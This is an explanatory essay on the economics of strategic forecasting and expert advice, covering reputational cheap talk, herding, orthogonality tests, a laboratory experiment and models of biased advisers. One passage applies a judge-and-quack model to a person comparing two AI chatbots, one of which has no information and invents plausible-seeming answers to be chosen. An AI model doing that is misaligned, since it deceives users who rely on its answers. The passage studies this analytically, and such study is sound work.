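# How reputation and competition distort expert forecasts and advice

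## What an honest forecast is and how forecasters are judged

Economic forecasters predict growth, inflation, interest rates and similar quantities, usually a few months to two years ahead. Companies, governments and households use these forecasts to plan. Many of the forecasts reach the public through surveys, in which a newspaper, newsletter or central bank collects predictions from a few dozen economists and publishes them together. Some surveys also name the economist whose forecast was closest. Readers tend to assume that each number is the forecaster's best guess, and economists who study strategic forecasting ask when a forecaster would benefit from publishing something else.

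In *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, Keane and Runkle (1990) argued that professional forecasts given to surveys can be taken at face value. Forecasters sell the same forecasts to clients, they reasoned, and so have a financial reason to report accurately what they expect. In *Are Financial Analysts Forecasts Of Corporate Profits Rational?* (1998), Keane and Runkle drew the same conclusion about stock analysts' predictions of company earnings, arguing that analysts' livelihoods depend on accuracy.

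*The Livingston Survey* (Croushore 1997) explains why the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the survey and employed Croushore, does not reveal which economist made which forecast. If it did, some participants "might shade their forecasts more toward the consensus" for fear of bad publicity, and others might make bold forecasts in the hope of getting noticed.

Keane and Runkle's premise that forecasters are rewarded for accuracy is plausible, but it implies honesty only if they aren't also rewarded for something else. Their point about clients could also count for or against the honesty of survey forecasts. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) found that respondents to an anonymous survey tend to submit the numbers they already publish elsewhere under their own names. If those public numbers are honest, the anonymous ones are too, but any distortion caused by publicity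 carries over to the anonymous survey.

### The honest forecast

Measuring how far a forecast departs from honesty requires knowing what the honest forecast would have been. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, supply a simple model that much later work builds on. Let x be next year's growth. Public information gives all forecasters the same belief about x, called the common prior, which is a normal distribution with mean μ and precision ν (one divided by the variance, so higher precision means less noise). Each forecaster also has a private signal s, which equals the true x plus normally distributed noise with precision τ. The signal can come from the forecaster's own model for interpreting public figures as well as from secret data. The model leaves out forecasters with a stake in what their audience does next, such as an analyst whose bank wants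 to sell the shares the analyst covers.

Suppose the forecaster starts at μ and moves some fraction w of the way toward the signal, reporting μ + w(s − μ). Two kinds of error creep in. The noise in the signal enters with weight w and adds w²/τ to the mean squared error. The forecast also misses part of any real departure of growth from the common prior, and this adds (1 − w)²/ν. A larger w makes the first worse and the second better. The total is smallest where w/τ = (1 − w)/ν, that is, where w = τ/(τ + ν). The honest forecast, written h, is then

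h = μ + [τ/(τ + ν)](s − μ)

and its mean squared error is 1/(τ + ν). Under these normal distributions h is also the forecaster's true expectation of growth given the signal, so no cleverer way of combining the two pieces of information would do better.

Suppose expected growth is 2%, which was the median forecast for 2026 in one American survey, according to CP24's *Economists see slightly faster US growth, sticky inflation in 2026* (2025). One forecaster's signal points to 4%, and the signal and the common prior are equally precise, with τ = ν = 1. The honest forecast is then 3%, halfway between the two. Its mean squared error is 0.5, or a typical miss of about 0.7 percentage points. Always reporting the raw signal would give a mean squared error of 1, as would ignoring the signal and always forecasting 2%. If the signal were three times as precise as the common prior, the honest forecast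 would be 3.5%, and if the prior were three times as precise as the signal, it would be 2.5%.

So a forecaster who privately sees signs of 4% growth and announces 3% is being honest, not timid. Caution here means shading the forecast, or reporting a number closer to 2% than the honest 3% is, and exaggeration means reporting one further from 2%.

### What honest forecasts look like in the data

Researchers never see the signal, so they cannot check a forecast against h directly. They can check whether the forecast predicts its own error. Fix any value of the signal. Growth then averages h, so the forecast error (forecast minus outcome) averages zero. This holds for every signal, hence for every value of the forecast, high or low. In symbols,

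E[h(h − x)] = E[h · E(h − x | s)] = 0.

Ottaviani and Sørensen call this the orthogonality property. In the example, growth averages 3% across all the years for which an honest forecaster predicted 3%.

When forecasts are dishonest, their errors are usually correlated with the forecasts themselves. Suppose growth averages 3% after a signal of 4% and 1% after a signal of 0%. If a forecaster shades, reporting 2.5% and 1.5%, the high forecasts are half a point too low on average and the low ones half a point too high, so forecast and error move in opposite directions. If a forecaster exaggerates, reporting 3.5% and 0.5%, the high forecasts are too high and the low ones too low, so forecast and error move together. An orthogonality test checks for either pattern.

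Runkle and Keane's *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?* is an introduction to tests of this kind, which check whether anything the forecaster knew could have predicted the error. The individual price forecasts in the paper appeared to pass. Passing is limited evidence of honesty, though. A forecaster who says 2% every year also passes, since a constant cannot predict anything, but that forecast uses none of the forecaster's private signal. An outsider can test whether forecasts made good use of public data, but has no record of a signal that the forecaster withheld.

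A failed test is ambiguous too, because forecasters can fail for reasons other than reputation or competition. The formula for h assumes that forecasters know how good their own signals are. Someone who believes that τ is 3 when it is really 1 will sincerely report 3.5% in the example, and will make the same errors as someone who exaggerates deliberately. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in private information explains biases in professional forecasts*, favour an explanation of this kind. A forecaster for whom predicting too much growth is worse than predicting too little can also fail the test, by deliberately forecasting less growth than they expect.

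Commentators often reach for a different kind of evidence, the fact that forecasts move around less than the economy does. Honest forecasts do this as well. The outcome equals the forecast plus a surprise, and orthogonality means that the two are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

V(x) = V(h) + V(x − h).

In the example, growth has a variance of 1, and honest forecasts account for only half of it. When growth turns out to be 4%, honest forecasts average 3%; when it turns out to be zero, they average 1%. A panel of honest economists will therefore underpredict booms and overpredict slumps, with nearly all of them erring in the same direction. Ottaviani and Sørensen remark that the popular press often mistakes this for herd behaviour. Comparing the errors with the forecasts is a better test of honesty than comparing them with the outcomes, because even honest forecasters' errors are related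 to the outcomes.

A narrow spread of forecasts within a single year does not prove herding either. Economists use that term for giving one's own information too little weight and staying near what others say or expect. For honest forecasters with independent signals, the variance of forecasts around their average is τ/(τ + ν)². This is small when the signals are very poor, because everyone stays near 2%, and also when they are very good, because everyone lands near the truth. With ν at 1, a panel with signals of precision 9 and a panel with signals of precision 1/9 both show a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across forecasters, but the mean squared error is 0.1 in the first panel and 0.9 in the second. The spread alone therefore cannot distinguish well-informed forecasters from poorly informed ones, and using it to detect herding requires first knowing the quality of their information.

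Forecasts do tend to spread out more when public information is less precise. The formula implies this because a lower ν raises τ/(τ + ν)² whatever the precision of the signals. Using growth forecasts that *Business Week* collected for 1972 to 2004, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that a year in which the average forecast missed by one more percentage point had a standard deviation across forecasters about 0.1 points larger. The estimate is only 1.8 times its standard error, so it is suggestive at best. Keane and Runkle found that public data could not account for the differences between forecasters, and inferred that forecasters must hold private information. But they assumed that forecasters were honest, and forecasters with identical information might also spread out on purpose.

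### Why firms publish forecasts

A forecast costs money to make, while the average of everyone else's is available almost free. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, notes that this average, the consensus forecast, has been more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, so it is odd that firms produce their own. The paper attributes this partly to internal planning, since a bank or manufacturer wants an economist who can explain the numbers to its managers, and partly to marketing. Economists at banks and securities firms advise clients, give speeches and talk to reporters, and consultants sell their own expertise. Surveys give them free publicity, which helps the most accurate forecasters more than it hurts the least accurate. *Business Week* profiled its most accurate forecaster, with a photograph, and the publisher of the newsletter *Blue Chip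 Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner in the winner's honour. Reporters had little reason to embarrass whoever came last, since the survey needed that firm to take part again.

The main American surveys differ in how much of this exposure they offer:

- The Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey*, which a newspaper columnist began in 1946, comes out every June and December and had 17 participants in June 2026. The Philadelphia Fed identifies individual answers only by number.
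- The Survey of Professional Forecasters, quarterly since 1968, is anonymous as well. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) drew on 32 forecasters.
- *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* has compiled dozens of forecasts every month since 1976.
- The National Association for Business Economics has surveyed its members since the early 1960s, and 42 forecasters took part in November 2025.
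- *Business Week* collected its forecasts at the end of each year.
- *The Wall Street Journal* prints each forecaster's name beside the prediction, which most surveys do not do, as Lakdawala (2025), in *Even professional economists can’t escape political bias*, points out.

### Three ways of judging a forecaster

Whether rewards distort forecasts depends on how the people who give them judge forecasters. The simplest rule is fixed in advance and depends only on the size of the error. Suppose an employer promises a bonus that shrinks with the squared error. For the forecaster in the example, the expected squared error of any report f is 0.5 + (f − 3)², so the best report is 3%. Ottaviani and Sørensen get the same answer for a rule based on the absolute error, because the same report minimises both expected errors under a normal distribution.

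With less tidy beliefs the rule has to be spelled out. Imagine a forecaster who sees an 80% chance of 3% growth and a 20% chance of a recession in which output falls by 2%. The mean of that belief is 2% and the median is 3%. Squared error rewards reporting the mean and absolute error rewards the median, and both reports are honest. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, complains that people who ask for forecasts rarely say which they want, and shows with a simulated, highly skewed asset price what can follow. A forecaster who knew the true process and reported its mean every day had an average absolute error of 0.97. A "pessimist" who said 0.05 every day, whatever happened, scored 0.96 and so came out ahead. On squared error the informed forecaster won easily, by 5.07 to 7.61. Hence the insistence on announcing the rule beforehand. (Statisticians have developed proper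 scoring rules, which extend the idea to reports of whole probabilities.)

Even a good scoring rule only weakly discourages small departures from an honest forecast. If the honest forecast is 3%, with an expected squared error of 0.5, reporting 3.1% adds only 0.01 to that error, and reporting 3.3% adds 0.09. A fairly small reward for something other than accuracy could outweigh that penalty.

Rank is one such reward. A contest also fixes its rule in advance, but the rule compares forecasters with one another. In a winner-take-all contest, only the forecast closest to the outcome earns anything, and the value of a correct forecast depends on how many rivals made the same one. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) reviews earlier proofs that forecasters who want to finish first make their reports more extreme, though it also identifies conditions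 under which they report almost truthfully. Rankings omit the size of errors, so a reader willing to study each forecaster's full record would not need them, but most readers won't put in that effort. In the 1999 version of their paper, Laster and colleagues distinguish intensive users, who follow a forecaster's record closely, from occasional users, who go to whoever did best last time.

Employers and clients, the third kind of judge, announce no rule. They compare what a forecaster said with what happened and form an opinion of the forecaster's talent. A good opinion brings better pay and a better career, so forecasters have what economists call a reputational incentive. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, explain why this incentive works differently from a bonus for accuracy, although Keane and Runkle in effect assumed the two were alike.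 Employers and clients judge talent by the quality of the private signal, since anyone can look up the common prior. If they believe a growth forecast of 3% is honest and know that the common prior was 2%, they can infer a signal of 4%. They will then grade the forecaster on that 4%, even though the forecaster privately expects growth of 3%.

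## Why advisers who want to look well informed hold back what they know

A forecaster who expects growth of 3% has reason to expect a poor judgment if employers will compare a signal of 4% with the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen built a theory of reputation on this mismatch. They assume that forecasters differ in talent, that talented ones tend to receive signals closer to the outcome, and that nobody, including the forecaster, knows how talented a particular forecaster is. (Forecasters who do know their own ability have a reason to exaggerate.) The forecaster cares only about how talented employers think he or she is once they have seen the outcome. Economists call this situation reputational cheap talk. The talk is called cheap because the choice of number affects the forecaster only through what employers conclude from it.

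### Why a trusted forecaster shades

Suppose employers believe that every forecast is honest, and so infer from a forecast of 3% that the forecaster's signal was 4%. When the growth figure is published, they compare it with 4%. The smaller the gap, the more talented they think the forecaster is.

The forecaster can anticipate this comparison. After a signal of 4%, the forecaster expects growth of 3%, with a variance of 0.5. If employers infer a signal of 4%, the expected squared gap between that signal and growth is 0.5 + (4 − 3)² = 1.5. If they infer a signal of 3%, it is 0.5, the lowest possible. The forecaster therefore wants employers to infer a signal of 3%, which equals the honest forecast. An honest colleague with that signal would publish 2.5%, so the forecaster publishes 2.5% rather than the honest 3%.

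The general formula follows in the same way. Write w for τ/(τ + ν), the honest weight on the signal. The forecaster wants employers to infer the signal h = μ + w(s − μ). Employers expect forecasts to lie a fraction w of the way from μ to the signal, so the forecaster reports μ + w(h − μ), which is

d = μ + [τ/(τ + ν)]²(s − μ).

The weight appears twice because the forecaster discounts the signal twice. An honest forecaster would also apply the first discount, since the signal is noisy. The forecaster applies the second because employers reverse the first when they infer the signal from the forecast.

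A signal well above the common prior has probably overshot the truth by chance, and in the example the expected overshoot is one percentage point. The forecaster knows this and lowers the forecast by that amount to avoid being judged for the error. An unusual forecast is risky for a forecaster's reputation because unusual signals are more often caused by noise.

Readers who take the shaded forecasts at face value get a mean squared error of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for honest forecasts. This loss is modest, about what one would expect given that squared error changes little near the honest forecast.

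### What happens when the audience knows

Employers might learn about the shading and correct for it. Anyone who knows the formula for d can infer a signal of 4% from a forecast of 2.5%. But the forecaster would still rather seem to have had a signal of 3%, and can do so by forecasting 2.25% to employers who make the correction. If employers correct for that as well, the forecaster moves to 2.125%, and so on toward 2%.

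Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the problem is general. Take any rule for turning signals into forecasts that lets the audience recover the signal. A forecaster with signal s does better by publishing the forecast that belongs to signal h, and s and h differ unless the signal happens to equal the common prior. So no equilibrium reveals everything the forecaster knows. (In an equilibrium the forecaster does as well as possible given how the audience reads forecasts, and the audience reads them correctly.)

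There is always an equilibrium that reveals nothing. If employers ignore forecasts, forecasters have no reason to put information into them, and employers are then right to ignore them. More usefully, there is an equilibrium in which the forecaster says only "high" or "low", according to whether the signal lies above or below the common prior. Employers can translate each word into the average growth that follows it:

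μ ± √(2τ/[πν(τ + ν)]).

In the example, this gives 2.56% for "high" and 1.44% for "low". A forecaster with a signal of 4% and one with a signal of 2.1% both say "high", so readers cannot tell them apart.

This arrangement is stable because the forecaster can no longer shade the report slightly. Someone with a signal above 2% thinks growth will more likely than not exceed 2%, and if it does, having said "high" will look better to employers than having said "low". The dividing line has to be at the common prior of 2%. Suppose employers expected "high" only from forecasters with signals above 3%. A forecaster with a signal of 3.2% would expect growth of 2.6%, think growth would probably be below 3%, and say "low".

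The two-message forecasts have a mean squared error of 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68, compared with 0.5 for honest forecasts and 0.625 for shaded forecasts read by a trusting audience. An audience that understands the forecaster's motives therefore gets less accurate forecasts than one that doesn't. The loss in accuracy compared with honest forecasts is larger when forecasters are well informed. If their signals were nine times as precise as the common prior, honest forecasts would have a mean squared error of 0.1, while "high" and "low" forecasts would have one of 0.43.

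On average, forecasters don't profit from holding back what they know. Employers who interpret forecasts correctly sometimes raise their opinion of a forecaster and sometimes lower it, but across all cases it averages out to what it was at the start. If the forecaster's reward is proportional to that opinion, expected pay is the same whether the forecasts reveal a lot or nothing. Clients get worse forecasts when forecasters hold back, and future employers learn less about whom to hire.

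The orthogonality test can distinguish between the two versions of the theory. Shaded forecasts fail the test. The messages "high" and "low", translated into forecasts of 2.56% and 1.44%, pass it even though they leave information out, because growth averages 2.56% after "high" and 1.44% after "low".

In the two-message equilibrium, equally skilled economists convey only two distinct messages, but the theory does not specify their wording. One economist might say 2.7% and another 3.1%, and an audience that understands the equilibrium might take both to mean "above 2%". The equilibrium is therefore hard to refute, even though no survey shows a panel publishing only two different numbers. Shading may be the more useful prediction in practice, since it can persist when some readers are naive, or when forecasters care partly about accuracy and partly about reputation.

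### When honesty survives

The distortion requires public information. If nobody knew anything about growth beforehand (ν close to zero), the honest forecast would be the signal itself. The forecaster would then expect growth to equal the number employers would judge, and would have no reason to shift it. The same is true when the signal is perfect. Economic forecasters, however, have some public information and imperfect signals.

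*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that full honesty fails not only with normal distributions but for almost any signal that can vary continuously and carries some information about talent. The two exceptions it identifies are rather artificial. In one, there is no public information. In the other, the signal is either exactly right or worthless, so any other number has zero chance of being exactly right. The distortion is toward the common prior whenever that prior is symmetric with a single peak and signals scatter symmetrically around the truth, but its direction can differ with other kinds of signal.

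Forecasters also become honest again if employers commit to judging only the size of the forecast error, as with the bonus for accuracy, but that commitment is hard to keep. If growth turns out to be 3.2%, an honest forecaster who predicted 3% missed by 0.2 points and one who predicted 2.6% missed by 0.6, so a rule based on errors favours the first. But an employer who works back to their signals finds that the first forecaster's signal was 4%, which is 0.8 points off, and that the second's was 3.2%, which is exactly right. For an employer who wants to hire talent, the second forecaster is the better choice. Forecasters who expect employers to reason this way will not behave as if only their errors counted.

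One mistake by employers would lead forecasters to be honest, just as a commitment would. If employers wrongly take the published forecast to be the raw signal, a forecaster who wants to seem to have had a signal of 3% publishes 3%, the honest number. Keane and Runkle's inference that career incentives lead to honest forecasts would hold if employers either were bound by a rule based on errors or made this mistake.

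### Copying an earlier adviser

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a forecaster herds on what everyone already expects, even with no colleague to imitate. The older and better-known theory is about imitation. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers worried about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know. In their model, two managers decide in turn, each with a good or bad private signal, and the second can follow the first regardless of their own signal.

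Scharfstein and Stein attributed this mainly to their assumption that able managers' signals resemble one another more than less able managers' signals do. Agreement is then evidence of ability. If a second manager contradicts the first, this suggests to the market that at least one of them is poorly informed, but if both make the same mistake, they may look like able managers who shared bad luck.

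In a comment on that article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) argued that the model produces herding without this correlation, except in degenerate cases. For example, suppose the public gives a boom a 60% chance and each adviser's signal is right 70% of the time, independently of the other's. The first adviser sees signs of a boom and truthfully says so, which raises the public's estimate to 78%. The second adviser sees signs of a slump, which lowers that adviser's own estimate from 78% to 60%. A boom is still more likely, so an adviser who wants to be proved right says "boom". An adviser who saw signs of a boom would say the same, so listeners learn nothing from the second opinion.

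The first adviser's statement becomes part of the common prior, so the second adviser faces the same pressure as a lone forecaster who knows what the public expects. Imitation can therefore arise without correlated signals, though they may well strengthen it.

The example also shows why full honesty is sometimes possible when there are only two possible signals. The first adviser, at a prior of 60%, would have reported signs of a slump truthfully too, because a signal that is right 70% of the time is enough to make a slump the more likely outcome. A forecaster with continuous signals can always misreport slightly, but an adviser with only two possible signals can lie only by reporting the opposite one, which benefits the adviser only when public opinion favors one outcome strongly enough.

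### A laboratory test

Outside a laboratory, researchers cannot observe an adviser's signal or vary how much the public knows. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, controlled both by using two-layered balls. Each ball has an outer shell, which is the signal, and a hidden core, which is the outcome to predict. Each layer is either blue or orange. A computer draws the ball from one of two urns with equal probability. In the informative urn the shell and core always match, while in the uninformative urn the shell's color is unrelated to the core's.

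One participant, the reporter, sees the shell and announces a colour. Another, the evaluator, hears the announcement, sees the core and estimates the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter's pay is proportional to this estimate, so the reporter wants to look well informed. The evaluator earns more for an accurate estimate. For simplicity, reporters who see blue must say blue, while those who see orange may say either colour. Reporters decide what to say if they see orange before they are shown the ball.

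The treatments differ in how much everyone knows in advance. In one, six of the ten balls in each urn have blue cores, and in the other, eight do. With six, a ball with an orange shell has a two-thirds chance of having an orange core, and telling the truth is one of several equilibria. With eight, the core still has a 57% chance of being blue when the shell is orange. A reporter who sees an orange shell then does better by lying, whatever evaluators believe about reporters, so truthful reporting cannot be an equilibrium.

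The experiment involved 94 participants in Milan over 64 rounds. Once they had some experience, reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time with six blue cores and 37% with eight. They therefore lied more when public information was stronger, as the theory predicts. The difference is statistically significant but not large, and reporters varied widely in their behaviour. Meloso and colleagues found that 41% mostly lied in both treatments and 30% mostly told the truth in both. Only 15% switched as predicted, from mostly truthful with six blue cores to mostly lying with eight.

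An earlier version of the paper by Meloso and colleagues emphasized that participants often told the truth even when lying would have helped them more, which standard theory did not predict. With eight blue cores, lying raised the evaluator's expected estimate by about 10 percentage points, yet more than a third of the plans were truthful. A dislike of lying is a plausible reason. The final version puts more weight on how common lying was even with six blue cores, where honesty could have been an equilibrium. This is less surprising, because honesty there had an advantage of only about 2 points over lying, and participants had little to learn from.

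The other unpredicted finding is that evaluators penalized a wrong "blue" more heavily in the treatment where it was weaker evidence that the reporter was poorly informed. A reporter who says "blue" when the core is orange may have been poorly informed or may have lied about an orange shell. Such lies were more common with eight blue cores than with six, so the error should have damaged the reporter's standing less with eight. Given how reporters actually behaved, the correct estimate of the chance that the reporter was well informed was 40% with six blue cores and 44% with eight. Evaluators' average estimates were 35% and 30%. Meloso and colleagues could reproduce this pattern with a model in which evaluators mistake accuracy for truthfulness. This mistake makes lying less attractive, a little like the accidental honesty that comes from confusing forecasts with signals, but the effect was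 too weak to make telling the truth the better strategy with eight blue cores.

To test whether mistrust was part of the problem, the researchers replaced the evaluators with computers in further sessions. Some computers were programmed to take every report as true. With six blue cores, this raised the share of truthful plans by 17 percentage points, to about two-thirds, but with eight the share hardly changed. Other computers were programmed to start without a firm view and learn from the reports they received. Reporters treated these much as they treated people. So the theory describes reporters fairly well when they know how the audience will judge them. Real audiences are harder to predict, and having an honest equilibrium available did little to help people reach it.

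The design tests the theory's central claim, that people will suppress an unlikely signal. It cannot measure how far a forecaster would distort a number, because each reporter had at most one possible lie, and at any time about half had none.

### When someone acts on the advice

In the theory so far, employers form an opinion and the outcome becomes known whatever the adviser said. But with much advice, a client may act on it and may learn whether the adviser was right only by doing so.

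Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, study an adviser who recommends either a safe option or a risky one, for instance a standard treatment or a new procedure. The safe option reveals nothing about the adviser and leaves the adviser's reputation where it was. If the client tries the risky option, everyone sees whether it worked. Let G be the reputational gain from a success and L the loss from a failure. The adviser recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

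L/(L + G).

If a failure would lose as much as a success would gain, a risk is worth taking only when its chance of success is above 50%. If a failure would lose three times as much, the threshold is 75%. Lukyanov and Vlasova conclude that advisers with high reputations are more cautious than others. They predict that these advisers recommend risks less often, but that the risks they do recommend succeed more often.

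That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that, as reputation rises, the loss from failure grows relative to the gain from success. This is plausible for a celebrated surgeon, whose reputation can't rise much further. But the paper acknowledges that the result would reverse if successes became more informative as reputation rose. The paper also suggests that clients follow famous advisers more often, which makes their failures more visible. This doesn't affect the threshold in the model, because a client who is more likely to follow the advice makes success and failure more visible in the same proportion. The model offers a possible reason for senior advisers to be cautious, but the paper has no data showing that the assumption holds.

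A client's effort can also affect how much a failed project damages an expert's reputation. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's *Endogenous Vindication*, an expert who has assessed a project favourably can issue a certificate or keep quiet. The client needs the certificate to go ahead, and then decides how hard to work. The project succeeds only if it was good to begin with and the client put in enough effort. If it fails after little effort, the expert can blame poor execution, but if the client worked hard, the assessment was probably wrong.

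Suppose the public thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert is highly able. A highly able expert's favourable assessments are right 90% of the time, and a less able expert's are right 60% of the time. A success raises the public's estimate that the expert is highly able to 60%, regardless of the client's effort. A failure lowers it to 44% if the client's effort gives a good project a 50% chance of success, and to 35% if it gives a good project an 80% chance.

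Making effort easier for the client therefore makes failure more damaging to the expert, even though it also makes success more likely. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that the expert may respond by permanently withholding certificates, which leaves the client with no project. Cutting the fixed cost of starting a project never has this effect, because it doesn't change the client's effort and so doesn't change what failure implies about the expert.

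This result assumes that experts dislike risk in their future income. In the model, the expert's wage rises in a straight line with the public's estimate, which is 50% on average after the project, as it was before. The expected wage is therefore the same whether or not the expert issues the certificate, so an expert who was indifferent to risk would lose nothing by issuing it. The result also assumes that experts can avoid the risk by staying silent. If the public occasionally sees reports about the expert's other work, it eventually learns the expert's ability, though clients may still wait a long time for advice. The theorem shows only that making effort easier can discourage advice, not that it usually does, and experts may have to be very averse to risk for this to happen.

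Both of these models give advisers new reasons for caution, but Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, find that a client's action can also remove an existing one. In their model, a judge listens to two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing, and must pick one. Each speaker wants only to be picked. The judge knows just enough about the truth to rule out some answers. The paper's main application is to people who compare answers from two AI chatbots, only one of which has access to the information needed.

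Suppose the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the judge's own information is off by at most 0.25. If only one speaker's answer is compatible with that information, the judge picks that speaker. If both are, and the quack's answers are spread out just as the truth is, the judge has no reason to prefer either, so suppose the judge tosses a coin. An invented answer near the middle has a 25% chance of seeming plausible, while one at the very end has only a 12.5% chance. The quack will therefore stick to moderate answers, much as Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster stays near the common prior, and the proposed equilibrium fails.

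If the judge tends to favour the more extreme of two plausible answers, the chance of picking the expert doesn't fall, because each speaker is equally likely to be the expert. Hörner and Onuchic show that this preference can exactly offset the disadvantage of extreme answers. In one version of the rule, the judge picks a plausible answer from the quack about 92% of the time if it lies at the end of the range and about 46% of the time if it lies in the middle. The quack then gains nothing by avoiding extreme answers. The expert does best to tell the truth, because a false answer is less likely to fit what the judge knows. The judge picks the expert about 89% of the time, and no other equilibrium gives a higher rate.

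In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the quack moves away from moderate answers because the judge has to choose between the two speakers and can pick either one when they seem equally credible. If each speaker's reward were the judge's belief itself, both would get 50% in every such case, and the quack would return to moderate answers. Having a second speaker is not enough by itself. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen let several experts care about how they compare with one another, and found that each behaves as if alone, provided that their signals are independent and their rewards are proportional to the audience's beliefs.

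Which assumption fits depends on why the adviser wants a good reputation. An economist who values the esteem of colleagues benefits directly from what they believe about her, while one competing for a single job benefits only if the employer chooses her. Even when advisers compete for a job, their honesty depends on the employer choosing the bolder of two equally credible candidates. The model doesn't require the employer to choose this way, and it has other equilibria, including one in which nobody says anything informative.

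## Why advisers who want to look impartial can give worse advice

Clients may doubt an adviser's motives as well as her knowledge. Suppose a social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. A racist would advise against it too, so a policy maker who hears this advice will think it more likely that the social scientist is racist. Morris (2001) uses this example in *Political Correctness* to introduce a model in which honest advisers hold back true reports because biased advisers would make the same ones. The honest adviser in the model wants exactly what the client wants, and cares about her reputation only because clients ignore advisers they distrust.

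### An honest adviser whom clients might think biased

In another of Morris's examples, an investor decides how much of a risky asset to buy. The asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and an adviser has a private signal about it that is right 75% of the time. An honest adviser wants the investor to buy the right amount. A biased adviser has stock to sell and always wants the investor to buy more. The investor can't tell which kind of adviser this is. The adviser says "buy" or "avoid", the investor decides, and everyone then sees how the asset did. Later the same adviser gives advice on a second, unrelated asset.

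No advice follows the second decision, so at that stage an honest adviser tells the truth and a biased one says "buy". The investor takes "buy" more seriously from an adviser with a better reputation, so both kinds of adviser want to protect their reputations during the first decision.

Suppose the investor initially sees a 50% chance that the adviser is honest, and expects an honest adviser to tell the truth. A biased adviser who cares equally about the two decisions will say "buy" both times, so an adviser who says "avoid" the first time must be honest. An honest adviser says "buy" before 75% of good outcomes, and a biased one says it before all of them. If the adviser says "buy" and the asset does well, the investor therefore lowers the chance that the adviser is honest to 0.75/(0.75 + 1), or 43%. If the asset does badly, the chance falls to 20%.

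So saying "buy" damages the adviser's reputation even when the advice turns out to be right. Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasters could improve their reputations by being close to the outcome, but here even an adviser who knew the asset would do well would look better after saying "avoid".

An honest adviser with a favourable signal has to weigh that damage against the harm a lie would do to the investor. Purchases range from 0 to 1, and the investor's loss is the squared distance between the purchase and the outcome (1 if the asset does well, 0 if it does badly). The ideal purchase therefore equals the probability that the asset does well, which is 0.75 after a favourable signal. The investor buys 0.58 on hearing "buy" and 0.25 on hearing "avoid", so lying raises the expected loss by about 0.22. The better reputation gained by lying lowers the expected loss on the second asset by only about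 0.019. With these numbers, an honest adviser tells the truth unless the second decision matters about twelve times as much as the first.

Two similar decisions are unlikely to meet that condition, though a long career might raise the stakes enough. Morris finds that extending the relationship has mixed effects: an honest adviser who keeps telling the truth will eventually earn a good reputation, but an honest adviser who is patient loses little by lying early on to earn it faster.

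### When no information gets through

Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough relative to the first, the first piece of advice conveys nothing. Honest advisers who care a great deal about the future say "avoid" more often to distinguish themselves from biased ones. "Buy" then comes mainly from biased advisers, so saying it damages an adviser's reputation more and persuades the investor less, which gives biased advisers less reason to say it. "Avoid" means little when nearly everyone says it, so an honest adviser does little harm by saying it falsely. Eventually both kinds of adviser give the same advice, and the investor learns nothing about either the asset or the adviser.

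An investor who understands this isn't misled on average, but buys with less information. In every equilibrium, the average purchase is 0.5, which matches the asset's chance of doing well.

The breakdown happens only when the current decision matters relatively little, which is when the client has the least to lose today. When the current decision matters enough, honest advisers tell the truth and the client gains from keeping track of reputations. A biased adviser who cares ten times as much about the second decision as about the first will sometimes admit to an unfavourable signal to seem honest, and the client also learns whom to trust later.

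In Morris's model, the client sees the outcome but still can't be sure that an adviser who was wrong is biased, because an honest adviser can be wrong by bad luck. If advisers' information were perfect, the client could treat anyone who gave wrong advice as biased, and advisers who cared enough about the future would tell the truth. The same would be true if advisers could later prove what they had seen. The theory therefore applies best to matters of judgement, which include most economic forecasts.

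It also requires clients to know which way a biased adviser would lean. If equal numbers of biased advisers favoured "buy" and "avoid", neither recommendation would make an adviser look more biased, and an honest adviser could tell the truth. Morris warns that this holds only when there are two possible reports. With more options, advisers would tend to cluster in the middle to avoid resembling either kind of biased adviser.

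### The mechanic nobody hires

Morris's client always listens to the adviser. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) show that concern for reputation can do more damage when clients are free to stay away. In their example, motorists decide one after another whether to hire a mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic has done but not which ones the cars needed. An honest mechanic wants every car to get the right repair, while a dishonest one replaces every engine.

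Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one is worth −2, and staying away is worth 0. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist. If all mechanics were honest, motorists would hire them and get the right repairs. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is dishonest. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a dishonest one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds of dishonesty. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 128 to 99, a probability of 56%, after seven replacements in a row. An eighth raises the probability to 72%. Even if honest mechanics always do the right repair, hiring is worthwhile only while the chance of dishonesty is below two-thirds, so eight replacements in a row would put the mechanic out of business.

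A single tune-up, on the other hand, proves that the mechanic is honest. Imagine an honest mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row, all of them worn out, and whose next customer also needs a new one. Replacing it is worth 1 today and nothing afterwards, because no more customers will come. A useless tune-up costs 2 today but brings in 1 from every later customer. If the mechanic values each customer δ times as much as the one before, the tune-up is the better choice when

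δ/(1 − δ) > 3,

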